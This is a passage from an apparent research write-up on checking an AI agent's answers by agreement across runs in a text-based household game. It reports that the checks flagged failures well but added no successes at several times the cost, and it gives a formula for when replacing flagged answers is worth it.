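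On 30 household tasks in a text-based game, successful runs had higher agreement than failed ones in 99% of pairs. But the method succeeded on the same 11 tasks as the model alone. In a larger test of 90 runs, the method and the model alone succeeded on the same 33, and the checking took 4.3 times as many calls.

Whether replacement helps depends on three rates. Among the answers that the system flags, let e be the share that are wrong, r the share of those that the replacement corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The average gain per flagged answer is:

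e × r − (1 − e) × h

Replacing flagged answers is worthwhile only if the net gain, the share corrected minus the share spoiled, exceeds the cost of the extra calls, measured in the same units. Suppose 60% of flagged answers are wrong and replacement spoils 20% of the right ones. If it corrects 30% of the wrong ones, the net gain is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. If it corrects only 10%, the net gain is 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02, so replacement does more harm than good even though the flags are just as accurate. In that case, the system should leave the answers alone or use the flags to withhold them or pass them to a person.
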